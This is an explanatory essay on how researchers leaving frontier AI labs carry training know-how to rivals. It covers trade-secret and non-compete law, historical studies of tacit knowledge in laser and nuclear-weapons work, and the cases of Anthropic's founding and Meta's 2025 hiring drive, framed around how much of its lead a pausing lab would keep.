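# Departing AI staff and the transfer of know-how to rival labs

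## What departing researchers know and what the law protects

Frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They hire from a small pool of researchers who change employers often. Everyone who leaves takes some of the old lab's know-how, meaning everything that helps a lab train a strong model, whether or not it is written down. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from Google Brain, a Google research group. Economists have seen the same pattern in older industries. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from companies that have more of it.

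These moves matter for AI safety because they could affect how much of its lead a lab would keep if it paused, meaning that it stopped training more capable frontier models while other labs continued. The lead can be measured by how many months a rival would need to match the lab's current capability. Some of the pausing lab's researchers would want to keep working at the frontier, and rivals would want to hire them. How much of the lead they would take with them depends on what kind of knowledge it consists of and how much of that knowledge their old employer can keep them from passing on.

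### Four kinds of know-how

Files are the most concrete kind of know-how. They include a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), the source code that runs the training, and the data. Nobody can memorise a set of weights, so a departing researcher who wants them has to copy them, which tends to leave traces. Files alone are also less useful than they might seem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025 that running a stolen model is not very difficult, but using it to develop the next model is substantially harder because its makers optimised it for a different computing cluster and set-up.

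A training recipe is the set of choices that produces a model: the mix of data, the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings fixed before a run, such as the learning rate), the order of the training stages and the design of the reinforcement learning. Some of these choices can be written down very briefly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in March 2025, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was worried about foreign espionage, but anyone who worked on a secret that short can also remember it and could explain it to a new colleague in an afternoon.

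Negative results, the approaches that a lab tried and dropped, rarely reach the public. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide to training language models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, opens with the complaint that published reports show only what worked. A researcher who remembers that a promising architecture stopped improving at large scale can, with one sentence in a planning meeting, save a new employer from repeating the experiments.

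Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that a person has but cannot fully write down. The standard example in AI is judging whether a training run is healthy. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, which should fall steadily over weeks. If it jumps, it may recover within hours, or the jump may mean corrupt data or a fault in the code that spreads the model over thousands of chips. The engineers must decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier checkpoint or stop, while computing costs keep rising. Lewis Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, mentions in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* a subtle bug of this sort that can spoil a run for days unnoticed, and adds that most of the decisions that mattered never appear in the final paper. People learn this judgement by sitting through many runs, much as the laser builders of the 1970s learned theirs from colleagues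 who already had a working device.

A departing researcher can take recipes, negative results and tacit knowledge to a new employer without copying anything. Taking files does require copying, but an engineer who cannot recite a million lines of code can often remember how the code is organised and write something similar.

### What a company has to prove

Companies that want to stop departing staff from taking know-how to rivals mostly turn to trade-secret law, partly because they lack alternatives. Attorneys in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the growing number of such suits to fierce competition for engineers and to the limited protection that other intellectual-property law gives AI technology. To win under the main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), a company has to show that it owned a valid secret and took reasonable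 steps to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it.

The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret broadly. The definition covers "all forms and types" of technical information, including methods, processes and code, "whether or how stored", so a method someone remembers can qualify as readily as one stored on a server. The information must also have actual or potential independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Even files can fail this condition. Proskauer's *Yield Dynamics, Inc. v. TEA Systems Corp* (2007) summarises a case in which a maker of chip-fabrication software sued a former employee over eight segments of source code under California's equivalent statute. The company lost because the segments lacked the required independent value.

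There is a good argument that the federal definition includes negative results, although it does not mention them. A list of failed experiments is technical information, and a competitor would pay for it. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp* (2010), a California appeal over stolen source code, Justice Rushing observed that a trade secret may concern a bare fact, such as the location of a mineral deposit. The fact that a certain method fails above a certain model size is similar.

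A lab that paused would not lose legal protection for its trade secrets merely because it stopped using them, since the law also protects information with potential value. But the secrets would become less valuable as the field moved on. Evan Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, discusses a Texas case with some resemblance to a pause. CreateAI, a pioneer of self-driving trucks, wound down its American trucking operations, and its former chief executive founded a company, Bot Auto, that stayed in the field. CreateAI sued over, among other things, its methods for categorising and labelling road data. Brown argues that expensive know-how from one generation of machine learning may be much less useful in the architecture that replaces it, even if nobody leaks it.

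Reasonable protection is the easier element for a frontier lab to establish. Courts have accepted confidentiality agreements, limits on access to those who need it, and controls on who enters a plant. But the protection has to cover everyone who receives the information. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (2002), a dispute between two lock manufacturers, the California Court of Appeal declined to treat one set of documents as secret because Schlage had shown them to a customer, Home Depot, and could not produce a secrecy agreement with it. A lab whose researchers describe a method in conference talks has the same problem on a larger scale.

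A person can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. Acquiring a secret is unlawful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading an employee to break a duty of secrecy. Disclosing or using a secret without consent is unlawful for anyone who learned it under a duty to keep it secret, and for anyone who knew or had reason to know that it came through such a person. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful.

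A researcher can disclose a trade secret without copying anything. For example, a researcher who signed a confidentiality agreement at one lab breaches a duty by telling a new lab's team the exact proportions of code, web text and synthetic data in the training data for the old lab's last model. If the new team knows where the numbers came from and trains on them, the new lab has used the secret and is liable too. The U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* provides for an injunction, damages for the owner's loss and the other side's gain, and, where the conduct was wilful and malicious, additional damages of up to twice that amount.

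The statute does not exempt memorised secrets. FindLaw's *The Cutting Edge of Trade Secret Law* recounts that judges once protected secrets in written or other tangible form but not those an employee had merely remembered. Now that memorised secrets can be protected, the difficulty is telling them apart from what the employee knows how to do.

### Where a secret ends and a skill begins

Courts in all fifty states agree that an employer cannot claim an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret. In *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*, Camilla Hrdy (2019) points out that this rule fits badly with the rest of trade secret doctrine. The law encourages employers to share secrets with their staff, provided they guard them, yet the same information loses its protection once it becomes part of the staff's general skill. The exclusion exists so that people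 can get better at their work and use those skills in their next job. No statute, including the DTSA, specifies where it applies.

Some of what an AI researcher knows is easy to classify. The data proportions in the example above are a secret, while the habit of checking the data pipeline first when the loss jumps is a skill, even if the old lab paid for all of the learning. Most of the valuable knowledge lies somewhere between the two. For example, a researcher may have learned over three years that reinforcement learning on a certain type of task goes wrong unless one first filters the tasks by difficulty. This looks like the lab's method when stated with thresholds and code, but like something any experienced person in the field would say when stated as a rule of thumb. Both are versions of the same knowledge, and a researcher who keeps quiet about the specific version cannot unlearn the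 general one.

Secrecy at the labs makes the problem worse. In a field with open publication, a court can compare the claimed secret with the literature and treat the overlap as common knowledge. Frontier labs publish only part of their work, so much of a researcher's know-how doesn't appear in the literature, and several labs may have found the same technique without knowing it. Hrdy finds that many courts ask only whether the information was generally known outside the company or known to the employee before taking the job. The uncertainty can therefore hurt departing researchers as well as employers, because someone who learned the trade inside a single lab could lose the right to practise much of it under that test.

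A company suing over a trade secret, however, has to describe it. The *Whyte* court, following an older case, required enough detail to separate the secret from the special knowledge of people skilled in the trade and to let the defendant see its boundaries. California also makes a plaintiff identify the secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand documents from the other side. Tacit knowledge can hardly meet such a standard, since nobody can write it down in full. Rushing's account of the law leads to the same conclusion, because trade-secret law protects the right to control the spread of information, and a sense for when a training run is going wrong is not information that one person can simply pass to another. Even if a lab owns the run logs, it does not own the skill a researcher developed by learning from them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that, in practice,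 confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information but do not prevent tacit expertise and general insights from spreading as researchers change jobs.

### Why California matters

If secrets are hard to separate from skills, an employer might prefer to keep a leaver away from competitors for a time by using a non-compete, a contract term that bars the leaver from working for them for a set period. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), most American states enforce non-competes if the period and the area are reasonable; Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, also allows them. But with a few exceptions, California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids every contract that restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. An amendment in force since January 2024 requires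 courts to read the section broadly and to void any employment non-compete that does not fit an exception, "no matter how narrowly tailored".

Employers have also tried to get the effect of a non-compete without the contract. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court can bar a former employee from a similar job at a competitor because the new work would unavoidably draw on the old employer's secrets, even without proof that the employee has taken or threatened to use any. In the leading case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law kept a PepsiCo executive from taking a job at Quaker Oats. The court reasoned that, without "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", the executive would rely on PepsiCo's plans when making decisions for Quaker. This is a plausible description of how people think, and it would fit an AI researcher at least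 as well as a beverage executive.

A California appeals court considered inevitable disclosure in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (Fybel, 2002). Douglas Whyte ran the Home Depot account for the lock maker Schlage, and left in June 2000 for an almost identical job at its competitor Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. When a court ordered him to return any confidential material, he handed over a garbage bag of shredded documents and some destroyed disks. The appeals court accepted that some of Schlage's information was secret, had serious concerns about the evidence, and was inclined to agree that the facts were strikingly similar to *PepsiCo*, but it still refused the injunction. The evidence of actual or threatened misappropriation conflicted, so the court had to read it in favour of the trial judge's ruling for Whyte. It rejected the inevitable disclosure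 doctrine completely, because the doctrine would retroactively impose a non-compete that the employee had never agreed to and the employer had never paid for.

Rejecting the inevitable disclosure doctrine was a minority position at the time; Fybel's survey found that most jurisdictions that had addressed the doctrine had adopted some form of it. Many courts outside California now reject it too. Their usual reason, according to Amanda Shoemaker's *How the FTC Ban on Noncompetes Will Impact Use of the Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2025), is that an employer that wanted protection from a former employee's competition should have asked for it in the contract. That leaves California employers with very little, because section 16600 voids such contracts too. Suing under the federal DTSA does not solve this, because the statute forbids injunctions that prevent a person from taking a job. Any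 conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows", and an injunction may not conflict with a state law against restraints on work.

*Silvaco* concerns the company that receives the know-how. Silvaco, which made software for simulating circuits, accused a competitor of building stolen source code into a rival product, then sued the competitor's customers, including Intel. Intel had only run the finished program and had never seen the source code. The court held that running a program is not "use" of the code behind it, just as someone who eats a pie does not use the recipe, even if the baker stole it. Rushing also remarked that a person who passively receives a trade secret, and neither discloses nor uses it, has not misappropriated it. Lawyers now cite the case for that broader proposition. Sarah Tishler (2026), in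 *XAI V. OpenAI*, describes it as a holding that mere possession without use is not misappropriation, and reports that federal courts in the region consistently apply the same principle. The remark was not necessary to the decision, since Intel never possessed the code. It also does not protect someone who takes files by improper means, because improper acquisition is itself a wrong. For the hiring lab, the principle means that it does not become liable just because a new employee knows another company's secrets.

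Under these rules, a California lab can rarely stop a researcher from leaving for a rival, and can rarely act against the rival until it has evidence of what the researcher or the rival has done. The rules govern much of the movement between American frontier labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco and Google and Meta have their headquarters nearby. A lab can act more easily when it has evidence of copying, since a download leaves a record. Remembered know-how leaves much less of a record, and it is hard to trace what happens inside a model from outside, which helped to defeat xAI's suit against OpenAI. Claims over negative results may be the hardest to pursue, because a rival benefits from those results by not running an experiment.

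Confidentiality agreements still bind people after they leave. Many researchers will honour them, and a careful employer will tell new staff to disclose nothing from their old job, as Whyte said Kwikset had done. This probably stops people from sharing a fair number of specific recipes, at least in their exact form. It does much less to stop a researcher from steering a new team away from a dead end without explaining why, or from looking at a loss curve and saying to stop the run. In California, that kind of knowledge, and most of what people remember without copying, can move between labs with almost no restriction.

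## Lasers and nuclear weapons: know-how that moves only with people

The law lets tacit knowledge move freely, but this matters only if rivals could not easily get the same knowledge another way, such as from published papers. Sociologists who studied lasers and nuclear weapons found that documents usually did not contain enough to build on, although an American experiment in the 1960s seems to be evidence to the contrary.

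### Building a laser from published papers

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins searched for every British laboratory that was building a TEA laser, and found seven, two of them government laboratories and five university departments (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). A TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure, whereas earlier gas lasers had failed above about half an atmosphere. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970, after two years of official secrecy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

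People who had never built one of these lasers found it much harder to do so. A considerable literature on the laser soon appeared, but nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

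Often, though, the authors did not know which details mattered. *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, gives the example of the wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, and its inductance, the tendency to oppose changes in current, was then too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, perhaps without knowing why it was there.

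Every laboratory that copied the laser successfully had learned from one that already had it working. Collins counted twelve such transfers. In four, someone spent a long period at the source laboratory, for example on a fellowship or student placement, while the other eight needed only visits and telephone calls. One visit was often not enough. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

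Second-hand knowledge of the laser did not help much. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. A lab that wanted a competitor's tacit knowledge would probably have the same problem if it hired a manager who had only heard about the training runs in meetings. It would need the engineers who kept the runs going. It would also have few alternatives to hiring, since frontier labs do not invite competitors to watch them work. Even the British universities, which had much less to lose, tended to answer visitors' questions without volunteering anything.

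Collins acknowledged that the TEA laser suited the argument unusually well, because the field was new and the work was practical. Contact was not strictly necessary, since a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. The literature also improved later. One article included scale drawings and part numbers, though an American group that used it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. So personal contact mainly saved time, and a rival would hope for the same benefit when hiring from a lab that is months ahead.

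### Judgement in weapons design

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments have spent enormous sums documenting how to design them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that tacit knowledge is still crucial to the work. Their article, reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the history of the weapons programmes and on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories.

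By the late 1980s American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines and the fastest computers in the world. They still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosive yield came within 25 per cent of it. Experienced designers used judgement to decide which parts of a simulation to trust and whether a small change in a component mattered. Interviewees said that a newcomer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimated that the country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and had given up.

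Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, arguing that they needed tests to maintain their judgement, so they had a reason to stress its importance. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognise this, but reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the simulations.

Attempts to copy existing weapons provide evidence that does not rely on designers' accounts of themselves. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the wartime American weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb later used on Nagasaki. Soviet physicists set out to copy it, but even with Stalin's full support they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, later said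 that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments they had to do.

Even access to a competitor's documents did not guarantee quick success. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Staff with the right clearance could read what Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon, and bad relations between the laboratories made it hard to get help in person. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and its first success came in March 1955. Reliance on documents may not have been the main cause, however, because Livermore had deliberately chosen a different approach.

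Britain's nuclear weapons programme is the closest parallel to a lab that hires a rival's staff. More than twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. After the war several of them compiled a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare Britain most of the work. Britain still took five years to test its first bomb. The former Los Alamos staff could list the components and explain the principle, but they had not worked on every area of the project, and they often knew what a component should be like but not how to make it. A 1944 plan provided for fewer than 400 staff across all of Britain's atomic research, but by 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on weapons alone.

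The twenty veterans of Los Alamos may still have made a substantial difference, but nobody knows how long the British work would have taken without them. Britain had to produce its own plutonium, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that almost all the programmes had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon, so the time they took is not a measure of how hard the design was. The British case shows that people who leave a large project take with them only knowledge of the parts they worked on, and that a few of them cannot replace the organisation or its equipment.

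### What a team loses when it stops

Knowledge that exists only in people can be lost. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons designers die without passing on their skills, a later generation would still have textbooks and diagrams but would have to go through something like the original process of invention. Disarmament researchers have taken up the idea. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

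MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that the knowledge might be lost after a gap of about two generations, far longer than any likely pause in AI training. But they also describe a three-year interruption that began in 1958, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons while its laboratories continued to design them. Designers came to rely more on their computer programs, and towards the end some senior staff left. One interviewee recalled that people started to "lose touch with reality", and another that young designers believed the calculations most once the experienced ones had gone. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile.

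A paused AI lab would be in a similar position. It would keep its code, logs and written recipes, and its researchers could still run small experiments and predict the results at larger scale. But they could not check those predictions against a new frontier run, and recruits could not learn by sitting through one. The lab's tacit knowledge would slowly decline, while researchers who left for competitors would keep practising and adding to theirs.

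How much know-how a lab loses during a pause depends on how long the pause lasts and who leaves. Three years without tests made American designers overconfident, but they did not forget how to design a weapon. A lab that stopped for six months and kept its senior engineers would probably lose very little through disuse. If half of those engineers left in the first month, it would lose a great deal, much faster than it would through disuse.

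### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. The laboratory wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth" to get the bomb, could do the same. Robert Selden joined the two physicists a year later. None of the three had worked on weapons. Their doctorates, all completed in 1964, were on topics such as radioactive decay and liquid helium.

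Livermore took care to keep tacit knowledge from reaching the three participants. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that the laboratory isolated them from its other staff and required all communication to be in writing, so that a raised eyebrow could not give anything away. This also deprived them of ordinary help from colleagues. In *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who coordinated the technical correspondence, noted that they could not explain and defend their ideas before a larger group. They still finished a design in December 1966, after what he put at three person-years of work.

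Whether the design would have worked is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that government reviewers blacked out nearly all of Livermore's evaluation. In the sentences that remain, two Livermore physicists wrote that their own calculations disagreed with the team's figures and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein concluded that the only evidence of success was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank had said the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. However, the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has since released a State Department notice from the time that called the design "workable". Livermore's 1969 report also states that the experiment was successful. The three most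 likely produced a design that would have exploded, although they may have been too confident about its yield.

The three physicists had a much narrower task than the Soviet and British programmes, so their result contradicts those histories less than it seems to. As Dobson and colleagues explain, Livermore left out the production of nuclear material and ruled out engineering and fabrication problems. The physicists did not have to build anything, whereas most of the difficulties that slowed the Soviet and British teams arose in making the parts and getting them to work together. The three were also designing a basic weapon. Judgement matters most in compact modern designs, where a small error can make the weapon fail, while older and larger weapons tolerate more error.

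Physicists in later weapons programmes also knew that a bomb was possible. Those at Los Alamos had not been sure of this and had pursued several approaches at once in case some failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare later programmes to children whose older siblings can ride a bicycle. Watching does not teach them to ride, but it stops them from concluding after the first few falls that it can't be done. An AI lab gives its rivals this kind of help whenever it releases a model with a new ability, even if none of its staff leave.

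The experiment's three young physicists also had skilled help from senior Livermore staff, who used only public techniques to carry out the calculations and experiments the three requested. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the work, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Dobson and Selden thought that working out the right questions was a major part of the problem. Someone from a lab that had already solved the problem could have supplied those questions on the first day.

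A strong team can work out many of a frontier model's design choices from papers once it knows the approach works. Getting a training run to work across thousands of chips is more like building the TEA laser, where practical experience saved months. Departing staff therefore probably help a rival most with problems that appear only at full scale, and least with ideas it could reconstruct from a published result.

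### What hiring does on average

The laser and weapons studies cover a few unusual projects, but economists have also measured what happens when ordinary companies hire from more productive ones. In *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012), Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov used Danish records that link manufacturing firms to their individual workers. They compared the productivity of each new worker's old firm with that of the hiring firm, then measured the hiring firm's productivity a year later. Firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive themselves, by the equivalent of 0.35 per cent a year for an average firm. The gain lasted for several years and was larger when the new workers were more educated or more skilled, or had spent longer at their old firm.

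Studies of patents can follow knowledge more directly. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu examined the patents of engineers who moved from American to foreign companies. The engineers were more likely to transfer knowledge from their old employer when their expertise was far from the new company's own and when they worked outside its core technologies. If the same holds in AI, a lab close behind the leader would learn less from each hire than one that had never trained a comparable model.

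These results support the view that knowledge moves with people, but they cannot show how much know-how a few AI researchers would take to a rival lab. The Danish figure covers all kinds of manufacturing workers, most of whom knew nothing that a competitor badly needed, so it probably understates the effect of hiring a senior researcher. It could also overstate the effect of hiring in general, because firms that attract workers from better competitors may already be improving for other reasons, and statistical controls only partly correct for this. Patents record only what a company chooses to disclose, and a training recipe is worth more if it stays secret.

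The larger difficulty is that a specialist's value varies so much. An engineer who knows why a rival's training runs keep failing could save it months, as a visitor who had seen the banister rail could have done for the laser builders, but would be little help to a lab that had already fixed the problem. Multiplying an average gain by the number of people who leave would therefore tell us very little about a pausing lab's lead. Groups of AI researchers who moved together, such as those who founded Anthropic in 2021 or joined Meta in 2025, are a closer comparison.

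## Teams that moved without files: Anthropic in 2021 and Meta in 2025

Two groups of AI researchers have changed labs without any former employer publicly accusing them of taking files. Several of OpenAI's leading researchers left in late 2020 and early 2021 to found Anthropic, and in the summer of 2025 Meta hired dozens of people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs. Both companies had a serious model within a year. The two cases are natural experiments on what people can carry in their heads, but messy ones, because both companies also had a lot to spend on computing.

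### From GPT-3 to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in January 2021 with co-founders who had all worked at OpenAI. Two of them, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, are the first two names on the May 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or weights. Two others, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model, its data and its computing budget grow. Their 2020 paper found that ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. A lab with curves like these can predict roughly how well a much larger model will do before training it.

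Anthropic first described a large model of its own in December 2021, eleven months after it started. The model had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3. One outside observer guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by the middle of 2021. Its first public release, Claude, came in March 2023, 26 months after the company started, but Anthropic had finished a version in the summer of 2022 and held it back. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on the same day as Claude. OpenAI could still build it after losing Anthropic's founders because most of what they knew also remained with their former colleagues.

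Other labs built similar models without any of Anthropic's founders. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies, reports that DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its paper and before Anthropic existed. Meta was the first lab to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed. Its OPT-175B appeared in May 2022, after 23 months, but according to estimates in the same series, the project took only 78 days, and most of the 23 months passed before Meta started. The difference between Meta's 23 months and Anthropic's eleven therefore doesn't show that the founders' knowledge saved a year.

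Published work explains some of this speed. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's dimensions, its learning rates and the proportions of its data sources, and the scaling-law paper gave the formulas. The series puts the total computing cost of GPT-3 at about $49 million, including about $12 million for the final training run. For OPT-175B the figures are $6 million and $1.7 million. So OpenAI spent something like $37 million on trial and error and early experiments, and Meta about $4 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and better chips had made computing cheaper in the meantime, but Meta seems to have avoided much of OpenAI's trial and error by reading about GPT-3. Meta still faced practical difficulties, including hardware failures that forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months.

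The founders also needed money for computing. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, names access to computing as the main obstacle for organisations that wanted a model like GPT-3. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, about two and a half times the estimated computing cost of the whole GPT-3 project, and another $580 million a year later. This money is hard to separate from the founders' know-how, because investors probably would not have given so much to a new company with no product if its founders had not built GPT-3. People who leave a leading lab can bring funding as well as knowledge to a new employer or company.

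Some of what the founders had learned turned out to be wrong. The 2020 scaling laws implied that a lab with more computing power should use most of it to make the model bigger. In 2022 DeepMind showed that training data should grow as fast as model size, which meant that models of GPT-3's generation were too large for the data they were trained on. A lab that hired the best experts of 2020 would also have acquired this mistake.

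Anthropic's history shows that a small team with enough money can rebuild roughly the previous generation of models from memory and published papers in about a year. This history is weak evidence of how much the team's memory contributed, because competitors without that knowledge were building similar models at about the same time. The founders' experience may have mattered most in letting a start-up with no code or computing cluster keep pace with DeepMind and Meta.

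### Meta's recruits and their models

Meta is in some ways a better test, because it had money and computers before it had the people. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, which had a lukewarm reception, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). Critics accused Meta of training the model on test questions, which a Meta executive denied (Fortune, 2026). The release didn't include a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, although OpenAI had released its first one seven months earlier. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided to rebuild the team.

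Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. At the end of June Zuckerberg sent staff a memo naming eleven recruits, seven of them from OpenAI and most of the others from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Together they had worked on almost every stage of building a model, including OpenAI's reasoning models and the first stage of training for Google's Gemini. One of them, Jack Rae, had earlier led the work on Gopher. By August, the press was reporting more than fifty recruits in total.

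Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's managers replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that the sums were not simply signing bonuses. Despite the high pay, at least three researchers had resigned by the end of August, two of them to return to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta.

The new lab then took nine months to release a model. In an interview published in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang said that a new team has to build its technical systems, prepare the data, train the model and then build further systems for the later stages of training, which takes many months. Experienced recruits can make fewer mistakes but still have to complete each step. A rival that already had working systems could use what a new researcher knew in its next training run, and would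 probably benefit sooner than Meta did.

Meta released the result, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave it 52 points on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests (*Muse Spark*, 2026). The larger of the two Llama 4 models had scored 18. According to The Next Web (2026), three rival models scored higher than Muse Spark: Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with 57 each, and Claude Opus 4.6 with 53.

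Meta released four more versions or models by October. The scores in the table also draw on Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. The last row comes from Liu's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？* (2026).

| Meta's model | Release | Months since July 2025 | Meta's score | Highest score at the time |
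|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 9 | 52 | 57 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 12 | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 13 | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | September 2026 | 14 | 62 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | 15 | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because Artificial Analysis kept revising the index. After one revision, the score of Muse Spark 1.3 (max) fell from 62 to 36, as Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* shows. The revisions also changed how close Meta appeared to be, with the first Muse Spark five points behind GPT-5.4 on the April index and eight points behind it (43 to 51) on the July index. Artificial Analysis had noted in April that Muse Spark did not stand out on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks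 by itself, so the April score probably overstated its ability somewhat.

The age of the rival models that Meta matched is a more useful measure. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 matched GPT-5.4, which had been available since at least early April, so Meta was three months or more behind the frontier. In September, the strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3 matched Claude Fable 5, the leading model in early July. The lag was then about two months, although Meta had given this version only to selected partners. In October, Muse Wonder Full came third on the index, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By this measure, Meta went from at least seven months behind on reasoning models to perhaps one or two months behind overall in about fifteen months.

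Some users found Muse Wonder weaker than its place on the index suggests. Liu quotes an engineer who spent $200 testing it on game-building and other programming, found it far worse than the leading labs' models, and suspected that Meta had tuned it for the tests. Another user spent $14.30 on a rocket scene that looked worse than one a Chinese model had made for $6.95. These are anecdotes, but the accusations over Llama 4 give some reason to take them seriously, and Meta may be further behind in practice than on the index.

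### Computing, management or know-how

Meta's models improved while its spending on computing rose fast. Witman reports that Meta expected capital expenditure of $130–145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before. It trained Muse Wonder in Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power (Fried 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). The recruits cost far less. Even if fifty people had each received $100 million in a single year, the $5 billion total would have been less than 4 per cent of the capital expenditure expected for 2026.

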